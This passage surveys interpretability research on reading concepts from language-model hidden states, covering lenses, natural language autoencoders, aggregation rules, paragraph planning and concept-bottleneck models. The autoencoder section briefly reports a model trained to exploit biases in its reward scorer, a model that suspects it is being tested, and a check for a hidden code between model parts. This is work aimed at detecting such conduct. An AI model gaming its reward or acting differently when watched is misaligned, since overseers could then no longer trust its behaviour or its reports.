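The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary entry, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, or return only part of it. In one prompt from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is so strong that light can't escape. To answer "event horizon", it should first infer that the object is a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that word alone doesn't identify a black hole. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not solve the problem in general, because a sum ignores word order.

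The paper's method, Concept Lens, first searches for candidate concepts. It takes tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking, not just the top few, and uses each as the first token of a possible concept. The model receives the original prompt followed by that token and completes the phrase. "Black" might lead to "black hole", among other phrases.

Next, the method derives a vector for each candidate *C*. It asks the model to remember the concept and then gives it a fixed, unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. Traces of the concept remain in the hidden states for that sentence. Subtracting the usual hidden state at each position and taking a weighted average isolates them:

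v(C) = Σ aₜ (hₜ(C) − mₜ)

Here hₜ(C) is the hidden state at position *t* of the sentence when the model is remembering *C*, mₜ is the average hidden state at that position, and the weights aₜ sum to one. If v(C) comes from a layer other than the one under study, the method looks for a vector at the studied layer that has nearly the same effect through the J-lens.

Finally, it scores each candidate by how closely the direction of its effect on the output matches the direction of the original hidden state's effect, and ranks phrases and single tokens in one list. In the example, "black hole" comes first. The score doesn't depend on how readily the model proposed a phrase. This matters because the search uses the prompt, and a model could produce "black hole" from the prompt alone.

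The researchers tested five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts, each of which hinted at a multi-token concept without naming it. The J-lens ranked the right concept in the top ten at some layer in the readable band for 36.6 per cent of prompts, and the R-lens did so for 54.5 per cent. Random rankings did so for less than 0.1 per cent. The template lens, an earlier method from Gurnee and colleagues, reached 21.7 per cent. It averages hidden states from just before a given word or phrase, so it can find only phrases on a list drawn up beforehand, and that list contained only about a quarter of the targets.

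Most of Concept Lens's failures come from the search. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases. They also split 500 ordinary words, such as "airport", into two tokens and derived a vector for each word from the pieces. In at least 98 per cent of cases, the derived vector was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to any of the other 499. This is the cleanest test of the derivation because the right answer is known. The right answer is uncertain for the prompts with hidden concepts, because a model may reach "event horizon" without representing a black hole.

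Swaps provide evidence on that point. The researchers paired prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about different concepts, then removed one concept's vector from the hidden state and added the other's. Depending on the model and lens, the other prompt's answer entered the top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials. In 16 to 59 per cent of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. With random directions, both changes occurred in at most 1.6 per cent. Removing the first concept without adding the second weakened the original answer but rarely produced the new one. These figures are not comparable with the 70 per cent for the spider example and others like it, because that test required the new answer to rank first.

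The method can also distinguish cases where the output looks much the same. For one phrase, "humour or irony" ranked third when the context made the phrase sarcastic and 4,930th when the context made it sincere.

### Turning a hidden state into a paragraph

Even a list of phrases leaves out how concepts relate to one another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a language model to describe the hidden state in free text. The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads those passages and produces an estimate ĥ. Both parts train to minimise the reconstruction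 error ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the loss of a sparse autoencoder without the sparsity penalty. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

The loss does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The descriptions stayed readable when the summaries were used, and the finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

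This suggests that one token position can hold a paragraph's worth of information. A description may cover the topic, the genre, the likely next words and plans for later ones. For a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and Claude Opus 4.6 then used that rhyme to end the next line. The 60 to 80 per cent can't be compared directly with the J-lens's 10 per cent, though, because a whole language model can rebuild much more from a description than a sum of fixed vectors can.

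Not every position holds everything the model has worked out. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion didn't appear in descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

The choice of layer also changes what the descriptions contain. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Just before the model's midpoint, descriptions mentioned that the scoring system was biased. Two-thirds of the way through, they named individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea behind them. To detect the motive, a designer would need the earlier layer.

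### How far to trust the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser often produced false claims about the text, and that these did not become less common with training. For a passage about Korean royal history, for example, its output wrongly said that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this difference can't show whether a particular claim is true.

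More worryingly, the two parts might have developed a private code, with the information hidden in word choice or order. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether editing the descriptions could change the model's behaviour. They rewrote the rabbit description to be about a mouse, rebuilt both versions as hidden states, and added the difference to the model at the line break. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the results were odd. In a second test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers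 much more often, which is harder to explain as simply promoting a word.

The figures on false claims only cover claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's own state are harder to verify. In one test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail someone and didn't mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but the verbaliser's description of its hidden state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and less frequent when they steered it away. This supports comparing how often the descriptions appear under different conditions, but it doesn't establish that any one of them is accurate, since the verbaliser is a language model and could infer more than the hidden state contains.

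### The same hidden state, read three ways

The table uses the black hole prompt to show how the methods differ. The first two results are real, but the autoencoder's description is invented for illustration.

| Method | What it returns | Is the list of concepts fixed in advance? | What would count against the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | "black", in eighth place | Yes, it is the model's vocabulary | Swapping the token's vector for another leaves the answer unchanged |
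| Concept Lens | "black hole", in first place | No, but the search has to propose the phrase | The phrase ranks just as high for an unrelated hidden state, or swapping it leaves "event horizon" in place |
| Natural language autoencoder | "Physics definition about an object whose gravity traps light; 'event horizon' likely next" | No | The text contradicts the claim, deleting it doesn't harm the reconstruction, or editing it doesn't change the output |

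A failed swap is less conclusive for the J-lens than for Concept Lens. "Black" may be only a fragment of the concept the model is using, so exchanging it for "white" could leave the answer unchanged even if the model did infer a black hole. With the autoencoder, a failed edit may mean that the description was wrong, that the reconstructor translated it badly, or that the model uses the concept at another layer. The mouse experiment provides some evidence for the last explanation. Replacing the whole hidden state with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, for which the researchers had trained the autoencoder at the layer known to hold the planned rhyme.

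## Finding concepts that belong to a sentence or a paragraph

A restaurant review can be a complaint even if most of its words are neutral on their own. The methods described so far read the hidden state at a single position, so deciding whether a sentence or paragraph contains a concept takes a further step. Researchers usually score every token for the concept and then combine the scores into one, a process they call aggregation.

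### Maximum, mean and last token

If the tokens of a text have scores s₁ to sₙ, the usual rules are

maximum = the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n

last token = sₙ

Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence scores 0.9 for "bad service" and the other 19, including the last, score 0.05. The maximum is 0.9, the mean is about 0.09 and the last token's score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum detects the complaint. The mean could also detect it with a lower threshold, since a sentence without a complaint would average 0.05, but the gap between the two means shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 100-token paragraph with one high score, the mean is below 0.06.

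The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring high by accident, a text without the concept triggers the detector 18 per cent of the time when it has 20 tokens and 63 per cent when it has 100. Some concept models likewise treat a concept as present during training if a single token scores high for it.

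The argument for using the last token is that, under causal attention, it is the only position in the sentence that can draw on the whole sentence, so its hidden state could hold a summary. But next-token training doesn't require a summary, because later positions can attend directly to any earlier word.

Researchers can also combine the hidden states first and then score the result. With a linear probe, averaging the hidden states gives the same score as averaging the token scores, because the average of w · h + b over all tokens equals w · (average h) + b. The order matters for the maximum, because taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens produces a vector that may not resemble any token's hidden state.

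### The strongest tokens are the most reliable

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared these rules on texts and images labelled to show where each concept occurs. The table shows their results for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The scores are F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. Each rule was tested with the layer and threshold that worked best for it on separate validation data.

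| Data | Random token | Last token | Mean | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (argumentative essays) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| COCO (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The maximum scored highest throughout, and the last token did no better than a random one. A special token that stands for the whole input scored second highest on the three text datasets, at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35.

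The maximum works because most tokens inside a concept's span look much like tokens outside it. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40 per cent of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one such token. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

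They trace the pattern to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Suppose a head responds to a concept and also adds more of that concept to the hidden state. From one layer to the next, the score of token *i* becomes

s′ᵢ = sᵢ + β × (weighted average of all the scores),

where β is the head's strength and the weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), with γ setting how sharply the head focuses. A token with a high score therefore attends mostly to other high scorers, while a token at zero averages over everything.

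In an invented example with β set to 0.5 and γ to 1, one token scores 2, another scores 1 and 18 others score 0. After one layer, the scores are 2.73, 1.31 and 0.08. The gap between the top two scores has grown by 42 per cent, and the gap between the second score and the rest by 24 per cent. With enough layers, the high scores would become relatively similar again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for that to happen. When they switched off heads of this kind, the gaps shrank more than when they switched off random heads. This is causal evidence that the heads affect the scores, but not that they affect the text the model writes.

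Sparse-autoencoder features are an exception to the rule. They performed about equally well at every threshold, probably because their training already sets weak activations to zero. Finding the threshold also requires labelled validation data. The task is only to detect whether a concept occurs anywhere in the text, which favours the maximum.

### Presence and amount

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) studied how much of a paragraph is about a concept, using sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences each for environmental, social and governance matters. The researchers combined the hidden states from four models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the result.

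The best rule for single sentences depended on the subject. The last token was best for environmental matters, with 95.1 per cent accuracy, and the maximum was best for the other two subjects. In ten-sentence paragraphs assembled with a known number of sentences on the subject, the mean followed that number most closely. Its rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 depending on the model and subject, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever rule had done best on single sentences. The sentences in these paragraphs were unrelated, so the result may not hold for ordinary prose, where one sentence often depends on another.

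The last token did far better here than in Goldberg and colleagues' tests, probably because of the prompt. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside an instruction that in most versions defined the subject and asked for a judgement. At the last token, the model was about to answer a question about the concept, so gathering the evidence there would help it answer. In a text without such a question, the last token may be an ordinary word.

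### Following a concept through a story

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, ran probes over longer texts one word at a time. They chose four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) and had GPT-4o write thousands of short texts in matched pairs, one with the concept and one without. On these texts, a probe for ambition trained on the average hidden state was more accurate than one trained on the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B. The average of the input vectors, before any layer had added context, already gave 87 per cent accuracy, so much of this task can be done from the text's vocabulary alone.

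Stories gave the opposite result. For each concept, the researchers generated 50 stories of three ten-sentence paragraphs, with one sentence linking each paragraph to the next. The concept appeared only in the two linking sentences. At layer 13, the probe on the newest token rose above 0.5 during these sentences and fell below it afterwards. The probe on the running average of all hidden states so far did not show this pattern. The second linking sentence is the twenty-second in the story, so if all sentences are equally long, it makes up less than 5 per cent of the average even when it ends.

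The failure comes from averaging over the whole story. An average that restarted with each sentence would give the linking sentence its full weight. The curves also combine 50 stories and smooth over ten words, so they don't show how reliable the probe would be on a single story.

The result is evidence against the last token's hidden state being a summary of a long text. If it were, the probe should still detect ambition from the eleventh sentence at the fifteenth. The model may still record the ambition in a direction that the probe can't detect, since the probe was trained on texts of at most a few sentences.

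In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about each emotion. The vectors tracked the emotion relevant at the current position and did not continuously record how any character felt. The model can still recover an earlier feeling by attending to the tokens where that emotion was active. A paragraph's mood may therefore have no single location in the model, even when its output reflects that mood.

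### Vectors for whole sentences

Another approach compares whole hidden states without naming any concept. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, reasoned that if vectors capture the meaning of sentences, two English sentences with similar vectors should have translations with similar vectors. They tested this on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, using sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels. They represented each sentence by its last token's vector, by the average of its last several tokens' vectors, or by a concatenation of those vectors, which preserves their order.

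For each English sentence, they found the nearest other English sentence and looked up how near the same pair was in Italian. A rank of 1 means that the two are nearest neighbours there too. Over *N* sentences,

information imbalance = 2 × (average rank)/(N − 1),

which is close to 0 for perfect prediction and about 1 for chance. With 1,000 sentences and an average rank of 50, it would be about 0.1. Representations built from many tokens predicted the translations considerably better than the last token alone, and the average did best. All of them worked best in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a sentence is spread over many tokens.

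The comparison is weaker because the researchers removed the final two tokens of every sentence, since these were consistently punctuation and made unrelated sentences look alike. Their "last token" is therefore usually a word near the end, and the test would have missed a summary at the full stop.

A follow-up by Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated meaning from grammar using about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words. Averaging made paraphrases look more alike, as it had with translations. Concatenation worked better for pairs with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings. With concatenation, their similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and averaging lowered it. This makes sense because an average discards word order. At the input, "dog bites man"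 and "man bites dog" have the same average. In informal tests, the last token showed the same patterns as the other two methods, but more weakly.

The researchers also built a meaning vector for each sentence by averaging its translations into six languages. After they removed this vector from the English sentence's vector, a search ranked the sentence's paraphrase in the top three 66 per cent of the time, down from 85. Removing another sentence's meaning vector lowered the figure only to 83. Removing a corresponding grammar vector cut a probe's accuracy at identifying the part-of-speech pattern from 85 to 10 per cent. But in the central layers, the meaning and grammar vectors together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the sentence vector's squared length. The researchers also didn't intervene during text generation, so the experiments don't show which parts of the sentence vector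 the model uses.

### Summaries at punctuation marks

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives causal evidence that a model can store a summary at a comma. In one experiment, the researchers took film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states at the commas alone. Accuracy dropped by 18 per cent. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the information must have come from other words, and the model was relying on the copy stored at the commas. The researchers estimated that the commas carried nearly half of the sentiment direction's contribution to the task.

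Not every model seems to gather a sentence's information at its full stop. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes tests that swapped hidden states between prompts. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, swapping the whole first sentence had a strong effect in the earliest layers, but the effect then fell sharply. Swapping only the full stop had its greatest effect at about the layer where this drop occurred, which suggests that the information had moved to the full stop. Swapping the full stop had little effect in Gemma.

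*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other minor words lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of long-text understanding. This is weaker evidence for stored summaries, because text without commas and articles is also unlike most of a model's training data, which could itself lower the scores.

### Features that last

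A concept that belongs to a paragraph should stay active for longer than one that belongs to a word. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't use this difference, since they treat each token separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a version that reserves some features for high-level concepts and trains them to stay similar across nearby tokens. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead let training determine how long each feature stays active.

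The first tests used ordinary autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature became active, later hidden states stayed aligned with its direction. The alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in control texts made of sentences from unrelated documents, so part of the alignment depends on the document as a whole.

Their own autoencoder gives each feature a running memory,

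mₜ = r mₜ₋₁ + (1 − r) aₜ,

where aₜ is the feature's activation at token *t* and *r* is a number below 1 that training sets separately for each feature. With *r* at 0.5, half the memory is gone after one token. With *r* at 0.99, losing half takes 69 tokens. Most features turned out to be short-lived. A linear probe that used only the longest-lasting ones could predict a text's subject nearly as well as a probe whose features the researchers had selected with subject labels.

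However, the memory is part of the autoencoder, not the language model. The alignment in real documents is evidence about the model itself, but it could arise either because the model carries the topic forward or because it works the topic out again at every token from the text it has read.

### A paragraph the model hasn't written yet

Models may also represent text they haven't written yet. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to decode the next paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it, where the model has finished one paragraph and not started another. It used up to a million texts written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which contained about ten million paragraphs, and decoded the hidden states in two ways.

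The first method, Continuation ParaScope, requires no training. It gives a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaces the hidden states there with the saved ones at every layer, and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. The second method trains a linear map from the saved hidden states to a SONAR embedding, a vector that a separate decoder can turn back into text.

The researchers compared the results with the model's original text. As a lower bound, they had the model write from the blank prompt alone. For other comparisons, they added the paragraph's first few tokens to the blank prompt, or gave the model the whole preceding text and had it write the paragraph again. They measured similarity with text embeddings, where 1 means identical, and had GPT-4o-mini grade how well the subject and details matched.

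| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

By overall similarity, the hidden states at the blank line hold about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. On subject, the linear map did better than the first ten tokens, which reached 51 per cent. These comparisons measure how much information the hidden states hold, not how far ahead in the text that information applies. For example, knowing that a paragraph will be about Mayan architecture helps to predict both its first sentence and its last.

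The signal weakens beyond the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues trained another linear map to predict an outline of the whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The predicted outline matched the response's subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24 per cent.

The next topic also appears late. The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which has separate tokens for the full stop and the blank line, using prompts that asked for two paragraphs on different topics. Across 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from positions before the blank line had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The average rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. Both topics were in the prompt, so the second one seems to become prominent only when the model is about to write about it. When the researchers mixed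 layers from two runs with different second topics, the layers between about 60 and 80 per cent of the model's depth had the most influence on the decoded paragraph's topic.

The baselines do not show how much of the decoded information is specific to the next paragraph. The model had already read the document's general subject in its instructions, and a decoder that recovered only that subject would easily beat a blank prompt. Comparing the decoded text with a guess based on the previous paragraph would help separate the two. The linear map might also have learned which paragraphs usually follow which subjects, and so add content that the hidden states lack. Continuation ParaScope avoids that problem because it has no training, but it matched the subject much less often.

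### Stored once or worked out again

Even perfect decoding wouldn't show that the model stores a concept for the paragraph. Later tokens might get the topic from the hidden state at the blank line, or each might attend to the instructions and recompute the topic. In the second case, the copy at the blank line would make no difference.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished these possibilities for rhyme. They had models complete couplets whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the last word of the second line. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, although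 replacing the hidden state at "fright" worked well. These two models apparently go back to the first line's rhyming word when they produce the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect by copying the rhyme from the word to the line break. The main results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, but the contrast between the models is clear. Claude Opus 4.6 followed an edited rhyme at the line break about half the time, so it seems more like Gemma.

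Other evidence of planning is open to both readings. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small non-linear probes on hidden states at the end of a prompt. The probes could predict the length of the response, or which of four animals a story would feature, well above chance. Their accuracy fell in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end. That would fit a plan that the model looks up when necessary, but also a change in how the model encodes the plan, which probes trained on the prompt could miss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. Hidden states in models trained on an artificial grammar were informative only about the next few tokens, but those in models trained to find paths were informative about later steps too.

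Nobody has yet run a paragraph-level equivalent of Ma and Rui's test on ParaScopes. Continuation ParaScope moves the hidden states into another run, but it shows only that they can steer a paragraph when later tokens have no other text to attend to. The table lists three tests in the original text that could distinguish the two explanations.

| Intervention | If the topic is stored at the blank line | If each token works it out again |
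|---|---|---|
| Replace the hidden states at the blank line with those from a run on another topic | The paragraph changes topic | The paragraph keeps its topic |
| Stop later tokens from attending to the blank line | The paragraph loses its topic | The paragraph keeps its topic |
| Stop later tokens from attending to anything before the blank line | The paragraph keeps its topic | The paragraph loses its topic |

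The first sentence of a new paragraph usually reveals its topic, so the model can read the topic there from then on. The tests would be more informative if they targeted something the opening doesn't reveal, such as an example that the instructions reserve for the last sentence. A model might also use both routes, in which case it could keep to the topic when attention is blocked on either one and would lose it only when both are blocked at once.

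## Adding a concept bottleneck to a pretrained language model

Being able to decode a topic from a trained model's hidden states doesn't show that the model uses that representation. A concept bottleneck is a layer of concept scores that the model's output depends on by design. Sun and colleagues showed how to add one to a pretrained language model. Their system, CB-LLM, has two versions. The classifier computes one list of concept scores for each text, and the text generator computes a new list at every token.

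### One list of scores for a whole text

Earlier bottlenecks for text needed expensive labels. Tan and colleagues' C3M combined human-labelled concepts with ones that ChatGPT proposed and labelled. In Text Bottleneck Models, also from 2023, GPT-4 proposed concepts based on misclassified examples. GPT-4 also scored every new text, so only a linear layer on top needed training.

Labelling this way takes one query per text and concept, hence the roughly 267 million queries that Sun and colleagues calculated for DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. When they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct label only 1,000 entries, it took 8.8 hours. At that rate, the full set would take about 200 days. CB-LLM labels it in 1.7 hours, as part of a process with five steps:

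1. **Propose concepts.** ChatGPT receives one prompt per class and lists features typical of that class. For negative Yelp reviews, the prompt gave examples such as "overpriced" and asked for 100 more.
2. **Score the texts.** A sentence-embedding model, which turns a passage into one vector, processes each text and each concept's name. The dot product of the two vectors replaces the human label: score = E(text) · E(concept).
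3. **Correct the scores.** Any negative score becomes zero, and so does the score of any concept that ChatGPT listed for a different class from the text's own.
4. **Train the concept layer.** The language model turns the text into one vector, and a new layer turns that vector into concept scores. Training adjusts both so that the pattern of scores matches the corrected labels.
5. **Train the final layer.** Negative concept scores become zero, and a sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the rest.

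CB-LLM, built on the small pretrained model RoBERTa, classified 98.06 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.78 per cent for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. The two models' accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on all four datasets, and CB-LLM was more accurate on two.

### The class label inside the concept labels

Much of this accuracy depends on the correction in step 3, which uses the label the classifier must later predict. Suppose the lobster review from earlier is labeled "positive". The scores below are invented.

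| Concept | Class ChatGPT listed it for | Similarity score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | Positive | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Great value for the price | Positive | −0.1 | 0 |
| Unprofessional service | Negative | 0.5 | 0 |

The waiter was rude, but the correction trains the model to score the review as containing no unprofessional service. If the reviewer had given the same meal a negative rating, the service score would have stayed at 0.5 and the food score would have become zero. Each unit therefore learns something like "unprofessional service in a negative review", which is partly a prediction of the class. The class label isn't available at test time, so the measured accuracy is valid. But because the units also learned to predict the class, the accuracy is weaker evidence that the named concepts are enough to classify the reviews.

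Without the correction, CB-LLM's accuracy on Yelp was 93.12 per cent. Sun and colleagues' stand-in for the two earlier methods, trained on only 1,000 texts labelled by Llama, reached 95.34 per cent. It also beat the uncorrected CB-LLM on two of the other three datasets, but did worse on all four when GPT-2 was the base model. Similarity scores take little enough computation to label every text, but each label is less reliable than one from a language model.

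One reason is that a similarity score can capture what a text is about but miss the opinion it expresses. For example, the film-review sentences that most strongly activated the unit for "clever and unexpected humor" included a complaint that the jokes relied on kicks to the crotch and spitting.

Crowdworkers nevertheless found that most units matched their names. They saw the texts that activated a unit most and rated from 1 to 5 how well those texts fit its name. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the stand-in 2.75, though they tied at 3.47 on film reviews. This test doesn't detect the effect of the correction, because a unit's strongest examples usually come from the class it was listed for. A positive review that mentions a rude waiter would be a better test.

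In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) measured how well the units detect their concepts, using another language model's labels as the reference. CB-LLM's F1 score was 56 out of 100 on both news and DBpedia, 25 on medical abstracts and 30 on film genres. C3M, which learned from a language model's labels, scored between 51 and 76, although the researchers tested its concept detection on only 1,000 texts. Both classified the texts about as well as an ordinary model on most of the datasets. Bhan and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and they had to convert CB-LLM's continuous scores to yes or no, which may have reduced its accuracy. Even so, CB-LLM predicted classes better than concepts, which is what the correction would be expected to produce.

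It also affects how to read the "overpriced" experiment, in which a checking model found a price complaint in 79 per cent of the reviews whose verdicts changed. Switching off "unappetizing food" changed 370 verdicts, and 85 per cent of those reviews complained about unappetizing food. Both units learned only from negative reviews, so switching one off may also remove some general evidence that the review is negative. That could explain some of the changed verdicts in reviews without the matching complaint, which made up the other 21 and 15 per cent.

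### Concept units at every token

The generating version of CB-LLM places the concept layer after the last transformer layer. At every position, two sets of units read the hidden state *h* in parallel. The named units produce a list *c*, with negative values set to zero, and the unsupervised channel produces a list *u*. A linear layer then computes the logits for the next token:

logits = A c + B u,

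where *A* and *B* are matrices of learned weights. The "sports" unit, for example, adds its value times one column of *A*.

However, the unsupervised units receive the same hidden state, so they can also encode that the text is about sport. Changing the "sports" unit may then have little effect.

Sun and colleagues deal with this through adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn against each other. A small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from *u*, while the unsupervised channel learns to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. The full loss has five terms:

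total loss = concept loss + token loss + detection loss + Σ pₖ log pₖ + λ × (penalty on A)

The concept loss trains the named units to match the concept label, and the token loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. The detection loss trains the adversarial classifier to be accurate. In the fourth term, pₖ is the probability that this classifier assigns to concept *k*. With four concepts, the sum is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each concept 25 per cent, so minimising it trains the channel to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. The last term keeps most weights in *A* small or zero. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

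A linear classifier is a reasonable choice here because the final layer is also linear, although it can miss information that *u* encodes nonlinearly. If no linear classifier can beat chance, the average value of *u* is the same for every concept, and so is the channel's average contribution to each token's logit. This is hard to achieve with real text, because almost anything that helps predict the next word in a football report, such as a recent mention of a goalkeeper, is also evidence that the text is about sport.

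While training a classifier, Bhan and colleagues add a temporary second channel, a direct path from the hidden state to the answer. They keep adding concepts until this path's share of the decision stops falling, then remove the path. The resulting classifiers used 10 to 13 concepts and lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy on three datasets, but 5 points on medical abstracts. A text generator would lose much more, because the second channel carries most of the information it needs to write a sentence. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies CB-LLM as a hybrid bottleneck, a type whose explanations match the computation less closely in exchange for better performance.

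### Steering Llama-3-8B

To test the generator, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with the new layers on four datasets. They set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the intended class. They also measured perplexity, which reflects how well the original Llama-3-8B predicts the generated text. A perplexity of 13 means that this model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

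| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steering success by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Steering success without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Steering success with adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |
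| Perplexity without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| Perplexity with adversarial training | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |

Adversarial training made steering much stronger, especially on DBpedia. Without it, steering scored 0.21 on DBpedia, which is three times chance, and 0.52 on news, which is twice chance. The named units therefore already had some influence, although Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. Detection worked well with or without adversarial training, as the most active unit identified a text's class about as often as a Llama model fine-tuned to classify.

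The perplexities are harder to interpret. On Yelp, perplexity rose from 6.62 to 12.39 without adversarial training and to 13.03 with it, so most of the increase must come from something else, such as the new layers. On film reviews, adversarial training nearly doubled perplexity, and on DBpedia CB-LLM had lower perplexity than the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and overall CB-LLM's perplexity was higher in 10 of 12 cases. They argue that these differences don't matter because disfluent text quickly reaches a perplexity of about 500. But a model can also achieve low perplexity by repeating itself or writing predictable sentences. Measuring how well CB-LLM predicts text written by people would be a better test of how much the bottleneck harms the model.

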